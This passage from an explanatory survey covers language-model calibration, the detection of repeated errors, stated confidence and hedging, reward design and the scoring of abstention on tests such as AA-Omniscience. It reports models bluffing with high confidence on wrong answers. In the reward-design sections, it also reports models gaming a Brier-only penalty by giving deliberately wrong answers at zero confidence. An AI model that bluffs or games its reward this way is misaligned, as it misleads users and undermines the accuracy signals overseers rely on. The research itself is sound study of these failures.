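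Changing the prompt can expose such errors. In a small test, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* reshuffled the answer options, and GPT-4.1's usual answer kept the same content in only 56% of cases. Some of the agreement among its earlier answers had come from an option's position in the list. Rewording a question is therefore a better way to check a chatbot's answer than repeating it.

Rewording is less likely to expose a misconception. Repeated samples show how a model distributes its probability among possible answers, and a model with a firm misconception gives most of that probability to a false one. If a false answer has a probability of 0.99, ten samples will all repeat it about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). A hundred samples would estimate the 0.99 more precisely without revealing that the answer is false. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that on some question sets nearly half of the unanimous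 answers were wrong.

### Detecting repeated errors

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much harder repeated errors are to detect. They called an error self-consistent if the model's main answer and 15 further samples all meant the same thing, and compared these errors with the rest on four open models and two sets of questions. The table gives the range of AUROC values:

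| Signal | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, plus a probe on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Among signals that need no training, semantic entropy goes from best to worst on errors where all the samples agree on the same wrong answer. These answers have zero entropy, the lowest possible value, so a right answer can at best tie with them. If 90% of right answers are also unanimous, the AUROC on these errors is 0.90 × ½, or 0.45, because each tie counts as half.

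The same arithmetic may explain why overall figures for semantic entropy so often fall short. A signal's overall AUROC is the average of its values on the two kinds of error, weighted by how common each kind is. With 0.90 on errors that vary, 0.45 on self-consistent errors, and a quarter of all errors self-consistent, the result is

0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.45 ≈ 0.79

That happens to match the average Farquhar and colleagues found, although their experiments may have had a different mix of errors. If half the errors were self-consistent, the figure would be about 0.68.

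Tan and colleagues found that larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer errors that varied across samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. If this trend continues, checking whether samples agree will catch a smaller share of models' errors, even as models make fewer of them.

Huang and colleagues report an even sharper failure, with the AUROC of semantic entropy falling from 0.78 in raw models to 0.51 in assistants. Farquhar and colleagues also used models trained as assistants but measured 0.79, which is hard to reconcile with this result. One possible explanation is that Huang and colleagues drew their repeated samples for near-certain errors. If the 0.51 describes only those errors, it is close to what the arithmetic above predicts.

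Probes did better on self-consistent errors, so the activations contain some information that repeated samples don't. But these probes were trained on errors of the same kind from the same set of questions. When Tan and colleagues trained probes on one set and tested them on the other, the AUROC on self-consistent errors was between 0.69 and 0.79.

A second model helped more because different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore ran the first model's answer through a second model and trained another probe on the second model's activations. When the much larger Qwen2.5-72B processed answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the best combination of the two probes gave no weight to the smaller model's activations.

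## How well stated confidence matches accuracy

A chatbot user can't train a probe and will seldom ask the same question ten times, but she can ask the model how sure it is. Lin, Hilton and Evans showed in 2022 that GPT-3 could learn to state its confidence, using its measured accuracy as the target. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the work that followed. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback were better calibrated in their stated confidence than in their answer probabilities. In 2024, Xiong and colleagues found that the confidence models stated was too high. Newer measurements show that the size of the error depends heavily on the model and on how hard the questions are.

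### Too high on hard questions, too low on easy ones

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, using a preregistered analysis plan. On average, the models stated 88% confidence but were right 79% of the time.

That average combines errors in both directions. The models were overconfident on logic problems from the law school admission test, where they got 59% right. On science trivia and SAT reading questions, where they did very well, all but the smallest model were underconfident. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. The simplest explanation is that difficulty lowers accuracy more than it lowers confidence, so stated confidence ends up too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

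Michael and colleagues wrote questions about lifespans so that they could vary the difficulty while keeping the task the same. Each question gives a model a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the true probability. With a margin of one year, the models stated 34% on average when the true probability was about 10%.

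Reasoning models did much better on this task, with an average ECE of 0.04 compared with 0.15 for ordinary chat models. The worst model, Claude Haiku 3, stated 80% confidence on average but had a 53% chance of being right. But a model that remembers the life tables can calculate these probabilities, so the task doesn't test how well it judges its own memory of an obscure fact.

The hard-easy effect is a problem for anyone who relies on a model's overall record. If the answers a model gives with 90% confidence have been right 90% of the time over a mixture of questions, they are probably right less often on the hard ones, where the user most needs a warning. A model with this fault fails Dawid's stricter test of calibration.

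### Numbers that beat a constant

For *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and put them to 15 models three times. A quarter of the questions test spatial reasoning, a quarter test exact arithmetic, and a quarter test recall of a particular word in a well-known book. The rest are about details that only someone who was there could know, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on 1 April 2026.

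The table shows five of the models and a human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. The last column is the Brier score each would have had if it had given its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. This is the uncertainty term in Murphy's formula.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.07 | 0.103 | 0.18 |
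| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 0.09 | 0.103 | 0.14 |
| Human volunteer | 71% | 0.05 | 0.105 | 0.21 |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 0.07 | 0.117 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 0.20 | 0.213 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.34 | 0.367 | 0.25 |

Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same Brier score (lower is better), but more of Gemini 3.1 Pro's score came from answering more questions correctly. Compared with giving the same confidence for every answer, Opus's stated confidence lowered its score by over two fifths, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by a little over a quarter. Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidence was no more useful than a constant. Taken at face value, the stated confidence of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models tested, was worse than a constant.

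Opus 4.6 gave confidence levels across the whole range and was right more often when its confidence was higher. Nearly all of Flash-Lite's confidence levels were either close to 25%, the chance level for four options, or between 80% and 100%, and they had little relation to its accuracy.

These results probably overstate how well calibrated the better models are. On the unanswerable questions, a model only has to recognize that the answer could not have been in its training data and give 25% confidence. That is easier than judging whether it has correctly recalled a fact that may well have been there.

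### Why crowding near the top ruins a threshold

According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), assistants with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for their confidence as a percentage, whether or not their answers are right.

Some much larger models do this as well. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six commercial models 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each. In one condition the models had only the relevant documents, and in the other they had to search a folder full of irrelevant ones. With only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of 90 or more out of 100. The average was 98.5, and 83% of the answers were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 spread its numbers more widely. The counts show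 how a reader would fare by accepting only answers marked 90 or above:

| Model and documents | All answers: right / wrong | Marked 90 or above: right / wrong | Selective accuracy at 90 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol, relevant only | 102 / 21 | 102 / 21 | 83% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, full folder | 97 / 26 | 96 / 22 | 81% |
| Fable 5, relevant only | 110 / 13 | 92 / 5 | 95% |
| Fable 5, full folder | 95 / 27 | 72 / 9 | 89% |

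With Fable 5 and the relevant documents, the threshold removes eight of the 13 errors but also removes 18 right answers. With GPT-5.6-sol, it removes nothing. A reader who knows the record can learn to read "98" as 83%, but like someone using source A, she still sees the same label on every answer.

She could try a threshold of 98 or 99. Scores that are close together can still separate right answers from wrong ones if the model tends to give 99 to the right ones and 97 to the wrong ones. In practice, models favour a few round values, so many answers tie, and moving the threshold by one point can discard a large share of them at once.

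The figures are rough, since there were only 41 different questions and the automatic grader rejected some right answers because of their format. With the full folder, 72% of the six models' wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80 or more, but a provisional regrading lowered that to about 50%. Sánchez found a substantial number of confident errors under every scoring method.

### Stated confidence against answer probabilities

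In their four-model experiment on abstention, Kumaran and colleagues also compared stated confidence with answer probabilities. They showed each model its own answer and asked it to choose one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In all four models, the chosen level discriminated between right and wrong answers less well than the recalibrated answer probabilities did. This is compatible with the 2023 result because Tian and colleagues compared calibration, not discrimination.

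Models' stated confidence and their answer probabilities overlapped only partly, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4. Each helped predict when a model would abstain, even after the researchers controlled for the other. So a model's stated confidence reflects an influence on its behaviour that its answer probabilities miss, but this influence is a poorer guide to whether the answer is right.

Both signals seem to come from a richer state inside the network. The researchers could predict 39% of the variance in Gemma's stated confidence and 58% of the variance in its probability-based confidence from its activations just before it answered, and the two predictions were largely independent. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites Miao and Ungar's related finding that activations carry a calibration signal and a stated-confidence signal in perpendicular directions. If so,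 a model's stated confidence may not draw on the best information the model has.

### Hedges in place of numbers

Chatbots more often express doubt in words. To measure how well the words fit, *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on ten datasets. It used the faithfulness formula described earlier, with Gemini 2.0 Flash rating how decisive each claim sounded.

They compared those ratings with human ratings. On 300 short hedged answers, the correlation was 0.67, compared with 0.21 for the rating method in the 2024 paper that introduced the formula, so faithfulness scores from the older method deserve less weight. Even a correlation of 0.67 accounts for less than half of the variation in human ratings.

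Without instructions about uncertainty, the models' wording matched their internal confidence poorly, and a general request to express uncertainty helped only slightly. Prompts that told a model to reflect on its confidence and express it in the answer helped more, raising faithfulness by up to 61%. Human judges preferred the resulting answers to those from the general request 83% of the time.

Methods that align confidence with accuracy sometimes made faithfulness worse, as a hedge does when a model repeats a false answer every time.

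These scores depend on what people take a hedge to mean. A model might use "perhaps" in its own consistent way, which a reader could learn. Liu and Cohan tested this on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 11 datasets. For each hedge, they averaged each model's internal confidence in the sentences where it used that hedge. If a model's other samples support its "perhaps" sentences 70% of the time on average, then "perhaps" means 70% for that model. They then checked how well this average predicted the model's internal confidence in new sentences with the same hedge.

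On new questions from the same dataset, the average error was between 0.08 and 0.16. On other datasets it was between 0.12 and 0.29, and for GPT-5 it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. Most models also tended to use the same hedge at higher internal confidence on datasets where they were more accurate. A reader who learned what "probably" meant on easy questions would therefore tend to overestimate the model's confidence on hard ones.

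Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors, 0.08 and 0.12, but its hedging phrases all went with nearly the same internal confidence, with a typical spread of only 8% of the average value. This makes the confidence behind each phrase easy to predict, so the small errors are less impressive than they look, and a reader learns almost nothing from the choice of phrase.

Most models kept their hedges in a similar order from one dataset to another, but much of that stability came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. So whether a model hedges is a more dependable sign of its doubt than whether it says "probably" or "possibly".

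### How post-training changes confidence

Post-training is everything that turns a raw model into an assistant. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 became the standard citation for the claim that post-training damages calibration. The near-certain errors that Huang and colleagues counted are one result of this damage. In their five pairs of models, the ECE of the answer probabilities was between 0.02 and 0.10 before post-training and between 0.26 and 0.40 after.

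They also followed one family of Llama models through the stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, came first and concentrated the model's probability on fewer options. Preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better-rated of two responses, then widened the gap between the model's top answer and the alternatives, even when the top answer was wrong.

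Many developers add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and reward the model for each right answer. In an experiment from *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), this training raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence on competition problems from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its confidence also varied less, with the variance falling from 0.006 to about 0.001.

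Supervised fine-tuning can also restore calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares three ways of training Qwen3-4B, which had already undergone reinforcement learning. The data covered seven tasks and included exercises in judging the model's own answers. After supervised fine-tuning, the model had an ECE of 0.034 and an AUROC of 0.88. Reinforcement learning on the same data narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy only by raising accuracy, and preference optimization had a similar result. The contrast with the Llama models suggests that the content of the training examples matters more than the type of training stage.

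The effect of training also depends on when someone measures confidence. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained copies of one 7-billion-parameter model in three ways and tested them on mathematics. They measured how sharply each copy's probabilities favoured particular next tokens, before and after it reasoned:

| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy by majority vote | Accuracy using only the most confident tenth |
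|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.53 | 60% | 54% |
| Distillation from a larger model | 0.64 | 59% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.32 | 57% | 63% |

(The AUROC is for telling problems the model would solve from those it would not. The last two columns compare a vote among all of a model's sampled solutions with a vote among the most confident ones.)

Before reasoning, the copy trained by reinforcement learning tended to be more confident on problems it later failed than on those it solved. After reasoning, it was the only one of the three copies whose confidence helped identify good solutions. Testing confidence at one point in the process therefore doesn't show whether it is reliable at another.

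### Why a right-or-wrong reward favours bluffing

Suppose a model is trained with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, the same scoring used in the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticize. Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right then earns more on average than "I don't know". If the model also states its confidence, that number doesn't affect the reward, so nothing in the training discourages it from stating 100%.

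Damani and colleagues added the Brier score as a penalty. With "correct" equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

The average reward is then

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero when q equals p, so the model scores highest on any given answer by stating that answer's true probability of being right. Its average score is then p², which rises with p, so the model should also give the answer most likely to be right. When p is 0.3, stating 30% scores 0.09 on average and stating 100% scores −0.40.

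This reward still doesn't encourage a model to abstain. If the grader treats "I don't know" as a wrong answer, abstaining earns at most zero, which is less than any honest guess earns. A model trained this way will likely answer every question and give low confidence scores to its guesses, much as Yona and colleagues recommend using hedges.

The two parts of the reward need the right balance. If the penalty is too heavy, a model can do better by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, which is perfectly calibrated. The average rewards show when this happens:

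| Reward | Honest answer, 30% chance of being right | Honest answer, 80% chance of being right | Deliberately wrong answer at 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong only | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Brier penalty only | −0.21 | −0.16 | 0 |
| Right-or-wrong minus Brier penalty | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Right-or-wrong minus twice the penalty | −0.12 | 0.48 | 0 |

With the penalty alone, a deliberate error scores better than any honest answer that is not certain to be right. The double penalty limits this to honest answers with less than a 50% chance of being right.

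### What happened when researchers tried it

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so that the model often lacked the evidence it needed. The results on new questions of the same kind were:

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
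| Right-or-wrong reward | 63% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| With the Brier penalty | 62% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 |

After training on the right-or-wrong reward, the model's ECE and Brier score both equalled its 37% error rate. A model that always stated 100% confidence would get the same scores and an AUROC of 0.50. The Brier penalty removed almost all of the miscalibration and lowered accuracy by about one point.

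The gain in discrimination was smaller. A model that was right 62% of the time and always stated 62% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.24, so most of the improvement from 0.37 to 0.21 came from calibration. The AUROC of 0.69 is slightly below the 0.71 in the simulation by Yona and colleagues, where abstaining withheld half of the right answers.

The reward affected calibration more than the instructions did. Prompting the model trained on the right-or-wrong reward to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the penalty had an ECE of 0.09 without this analysis.

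In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested for and found the deliberate errors that the theory predicts. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the Brier penalty alone, its accuracy fell almost to zero on all four datasets. Some of its answers were just "Unknown", with a confidence of 0.

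The double penalty reduced accuracy much more on some questions than on others. On questions with missing paragraphs, accuracy was 53% on the easy ones and 10% on the hard ones, compared with 63% and 21% under the right-or-wrong reward. This fits the prediction that the model gives up on questions it is unlikely to get right. Accuracy collapsed on one set of mathematics problems but hardly changed on another. With the single penalty, accuracy was close to that under the right-or-wrong reward on all four sets of questions.

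Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to the scoring scheme that Kalai and colleagues propose for tests. A test with threshold t gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above t. Stating a confidence of c is equivalent to answering on every test with a threshold below c and abstaining on the rest. Weighting each test's score by 2(1 − t) and adding up the scores over all thresholds gives exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues used. A single honest statement of confidence is therefore useful to readers with many different thresholds.

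Other weights change which mistakes the reward penalizes most. Rewards that penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence generally produced less overconfident models, which might suit a medical chatbot. But the most cautious of these rewards reduced accuracy on easy problems in one mathematics set from 53% to 33%, even though in theory it gives no incentive to answer wrongly.

Improving calibration can also worsen discrimination. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tracks three methods of this kind, including that of Damani and colleagues, during training. The Brier score and ECE improved, but AUROC fell. A model can reduce its ECE by lowering all its confidence scores towards its average accuracy, but if the scores move closer together or lose their order, the model becomes more like source A.

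One likely cause is that the models tried only a few different confidence values on each question, so the reward had few alternatives to reinforce. A preliminary stage of supervised training doubled the number of values they tried. Reinforcement learning after this stage led to better Brier scores, ECE and AUROC than reinforcement learning alone, with no loss of accuracy.

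## When models decline to answer

Adding a Brier penalty to a model's reward can teach it to mark its guesses as uncertain, but not to withhold them. Whether a model learns to say "I don't know" depends a good deal on how people score its answers, and most tests don't reward it for doing so.

### Tests that reward guessing

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the final version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, opens with three chatbots' answers to the question "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none said it didn't know or asked for context.

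Developers use test scores to choose their data, training methods and final models, so a scoring rule can shape a model's behaviour even if nobody trains on the test. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a reply that does not help the user and a 5 or 6 for a fair reply with factual errors, so an abstention may score below a partly false answer.

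Two OpenAI models show what accuracy alone can hide. Kalai and colleagues ran both on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, first without mentioning any scoring rule and then with an instruction always to give a best guess:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 43% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | 20% |
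| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | 22% |

On an ordinary leaderboard, o4-mini scores almost five points higher than GPT-5-mini, although it makes nearly four times as many errors. When both models have to guess, GPT-5-mini scores slightly higher, so it trailed on the leaderboard only because it abstained.

The last row also gives a rough estimate of how abstaining affected GPT-5-mini's results. Abstaining prevented 73% of the errors the model would have made, but also 27% of its right answers. More than half of the answers it did give were still wrong, so a reader could not have relied on them just because the model sometimes abstained.

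### The penalty rule

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to subtract points for errors and to tell the model how many. In the scoring scheme described earlier, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t), where t is the confidence threshold. A model with a chance p of being right then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

by answering, which is above zero only when p is above t.

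An error costs 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. (The 2025 paper gives 2 points for 75%, which doesn't fit its own formula.) The table shows the average score for answering at different levels of confidence:

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −5.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
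| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

This is Chow's reject rule expressed as exam marks. India's engineering entrance exam, the JEE, and earlier versions of the American SAT used it by deducting points for wrong answers. A tester can create the same incentive by giving t points for abstaining and none for an error, which Kalai and colleagues find easier to explain. If abstaining earns 75% of the credit, guessing is worthwhile only when the guess is more than 75% likely to be right.

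Penalties for errors are an old idea in research on hallucination. The new part of the proposal is to state the penalty in the prompt, and to do so in the tests that developers already compete on, such as the programming test SWE-bench, instead of in separate hallucination tests. Without a stated penalty, whether a cautious model does better than one that guesses more often depends on how much errors matter, so no fallible model is best in general. If the prompt states the penalty, the same model can guess in a quiz and decline to answer a question about drug doses when it is unsure.

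Kalai and colleagues tested whether the rule would change which methods look good. They took four leading models of early 2026 and added a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice, checks whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. Their published scores imply the following results on SimpleQA, per 100 questions and with no scoring rule in the prompt:

| | Right / wrong without safeguard | Right / wrong with safeguard | Selective accuracy |
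|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 / 28 | 61 / 9 | 72% → 87% |
| GPT-5 | 49 / 44 | 42 / 14 | 53% → 75% |
| Grok 4 | 49 / 47 | 36 / 15 | 51% → 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 / 30 | 34 / 20 | 55% → 63% |

The safeguard lowers every model's accuracy, but with a penalty of 1 point it raises every model's score, and GPT-5's rises from 0.05 to 0.28. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected a method that removed two thirds of GPT-5's errors. The remaining errors are presumably mostly ones that the model repeats, which comparing two answers can't catch.

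Users rarely tell a chatbot how bad an error would be. Even a model that follows stated penalties perfectly has to set its own threshold for answering in ordinary conversation, and a test with a stated penalty doesn't measure that threshold.

### How AA-Omniscience scores abstention

The most detailed public record of how often leading models abstain comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently of their developers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test. An automated system wrote 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Each question has one short, exact answer that is meant to be so difficult that only an expert would know it. Models get no search engine or other tools. They are told in the prompt that they should answer only if they are confident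 and that abstaining is better than being wrong.

Another language model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question is about the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place, and the correct answer is 24.8. "25" is partially correct because it is accurate but not precise enough, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted.

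The main result is a net score, which runs from −100 to 100:

net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

The score subtracts as much for an error as it adds for a right answer, so this is the penalty rule with a threshold of 50%. But the prompt requires confidence without including the penalty, and a model that took "confident" to mean 90% sure would abstain too often to get the best net score. A wrong answer also loses a point whether the model states it flatly or calls it a guess, so the test can't measure the kind of hedging that Yona and colleagues favour.

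Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partially correct + not attempted)

The denominator leaves out the right answers. The rate is therefore the share of questions a model gets wrong out of those it fails to answer correctly, and not the share of its answers that are false. It measures how often a model bluffs when it lacks the answer. A reader deciding whether to believe an answer needs a different figure, the selective accuracy, and the two can come apart badly. In the first results, from November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the lower hallucination rates, 26%, and GPT-5 had one of 81%. But Haiku got only 16% of the questions right and GPT-5 got 39%. Per 100 questions this works out as follows:

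- Haiku failed to answer 84 questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 26% of them, or about 22. With 16 right answers, its selective accuracy was about 42%.
- GPT-5 failed to answer 61 correctly and gave wrong answers to 81% of them, or about 49. With 39 right answers, its selective accuracy was about 44%.

Jackson and colleagues class Haiku among the more reliable models, and it was more reliable in the sense that it bluffed much less often. But the answers it gave were wrong slightly more often than GPT-5's. In a later version of the Artificial Analysis ranking, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. A model can get such a rate simply by hardly ever answering.

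The net score also has a weakness, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. A model that abstained from every question would score 0, which would have ranked it fourth out of 36 models in November 2025.

### Equal scores, unequal answers

Two models with the same net score can be very different to rely on. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an article from 30 September, reports results for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the original questions. The first, second and last columns below are the published figures, and the others follow from them:

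| | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong | Selective accuracy | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50% | 15% | about 7.5% | 87% | 42 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 51% | about 19% | 77% | 43 |

Out of every 100 questions, Argon failed to answer 50 correctly and gave wrong answers to 15% of those, or 7.5. Astra failed to answer 37 correctly and gave wrong answers to 51% of those, or about 19. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones gives net scores of 42.5 and 44, which differ slightly from the published scores because all the figures are rounded. The net scores are close because Astra gives 13 more right answers per 100 questions but also about 11 more wrong ones, and each wrong answer loses one point. Someone who believes whatever the model says would be misled by almost one in four of Astra's answers, compared with about one in eight of Argon's.

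These selective accuracies leave out partially correct answers because Artificial Analysis doesn't give their number in the article. If Argon gave 3 partially correct answers per 100 questions, only 83% of its answers would be fully correct.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which drops the questions that had become too easy, so scores from the two versions are not comparable. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* showed these leaders at about the start of November:

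- Gemini 4 Carbon, at high reasoning effort, had the best net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%.
- Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46.
- Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

Fable's net score is 22 points below its accuracy, so it answered about 22% of the questions incorrectly. Wrong answers and abstentions together made up 32% of the questions, which gives a hallucination rate of around 69% (22 out of 32). When it did answer, it was right about 76% of the time.

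For Carbon, let c be the number of right answers per 100 questions. Its errors are 11% of the rest, so

c − 0.11 × (100 − c) = 54

which makes c about 59 and its errors a little under 5. About 93% of its answers were right.

Argon's accuracy is less certain. Its net score was not among the top three, so it was at most 46. With a 4% hallucination rate, this means Argon got at most about 48% right and about 2% wrong. Its selective accuracy would be about 96% if it got 48% right, and about 94% if it got 40% right. Fable's net score was therefore at least as good as Argon's, although about one in four of Fable's answers was wrong, compared with only about one in twenty of Argon's.

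Argon's hallucination rate fell from 15% on the old questions to 4% on the new ones, which is puzzling. Removing easy questions doesn't readily explain the fall, because it mainly removes right answers, which the rate doesn't count. The fall may reflect a change in the model, its settings or the grading, and it is a reason not to treat 4% as a fixed property of Argon.

Which model is best depends on what an error costs. The table applies the penalty rule to the two models whose results are known well enough:

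| Penalty for an error | Threshold | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 59 | 68 |
| 1 | 50% | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 75% | 45 | 2 |
| 9 | 90% | about 17 | −130 |

Fable is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Carbon gives at least ten more right answers than Argon per 100 questions and two or three more wrong ones, so it is the better choice of the two unless a wrong answer does at least four times as much harm as a right answer does good. These comparisons assume that the user believes every answer. Fable might look much better to someone who believed only its most confident answers, but AA-Omniscience doesn't record confidence.

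### What the results do to the conjecture

Yona and colleagues conjecture that models can't remove most of their errors without losing many right answers. In their simulation, at an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% also removed about half of the right answers. AA-Omniscience is a fair test of the conjecture because it uses the kind of question their argument covers.

Carbon gives wrong answers to under 5% of the questions and right answers to 59%. Nobody has published how many it would get right if it had to guess every time, but the figure can't be above 95%, because it gets nearly 5% wrong even when it is free to abstain. So it lost at most 38% of its right answers, and a loss of half is arithmetically impossible. A realistic figure is lower still:

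| Right answers if Carbon always guessed | Share of them lost by abstaining | AUROC of the decision to answer |
|---|---|---|
| 68% (equal to Fable, the most accurate model) | 14% | 0.86 |
| 75% | 22% | 0.80 |
| 95% (the most that is possible) | 38% | not meaningful |

The last column gives the AUROC when the decision to answer is treated as a confidence signal with only two levels. An underlying signal with more levels would have a higher AUROC. In the middle row, abstaining reduces the error rate from 25% to just under 5%, as in the simulation, but also withholds 22% of the right answers. The simulated model with an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range that Yona and colleagues found in the literature, lost 28%.

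This rules out the strict version of the conjecture, that current models cannot perform this well. Scores have also risen quickly. In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8, with about 54% of its answers right, and only three models scored above zero. By the following September, models had reached 43 on the same questions.

A weaker version of the claim still holds. Even Carbon's answers are wrong about 7% of the time, and removing those last errors could require a large tradeoff. Knowing when to abstain is also easier when most questions are either familiar to a model or entirely foreign to it than when many involve facts it has only partly learned. Most of the other leading models still bluff, and it's unclear from the scores alone whether they lack Carbon's ability to recognize its errors or whether their developers chose to have them answer anyway.

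Developers may have trained on the test questions, which would make such scores less reliable. Artificial Analysis keeps part of the set private, and across 86 models the net scores on the public and private parts differed by only 0.2 points on average. This comparison does not show whether models behave the same way outside the test.

### Whether models obey a stated penalty

A model that can predict when it is likely to be wrong should also be able to adjust its caution to the stakes. Kalai and colleagues gave their four leading models the scoring rule with thresholds of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%. They report that, in all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose.

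All four models abstained far too rarely. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, they all scored below zero, so each would have done better by not answering any questions. A negative score also means that their selective accuracy was below the threshold. When told to answer only if they were more than 75% sure, they were right on fewer than 75% of the questions they answered, and they also fell short when the threshold was 90%. A user who relied on these thresholds would have trusted the answers too much.

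Two other studies from 2026 examined which part of the instruction the models respond to. In *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model first chooses whether to answer. If it abstains, the researchers then make it guess, to check whether abstaining was right. They ask the model for its confidence, tell it the points for each outcome, and give it a few principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and abstaining earns 0.4. Answering at confidence p earns 2p − 1 points on average, which is more than 0.4 only when p is above 70%.

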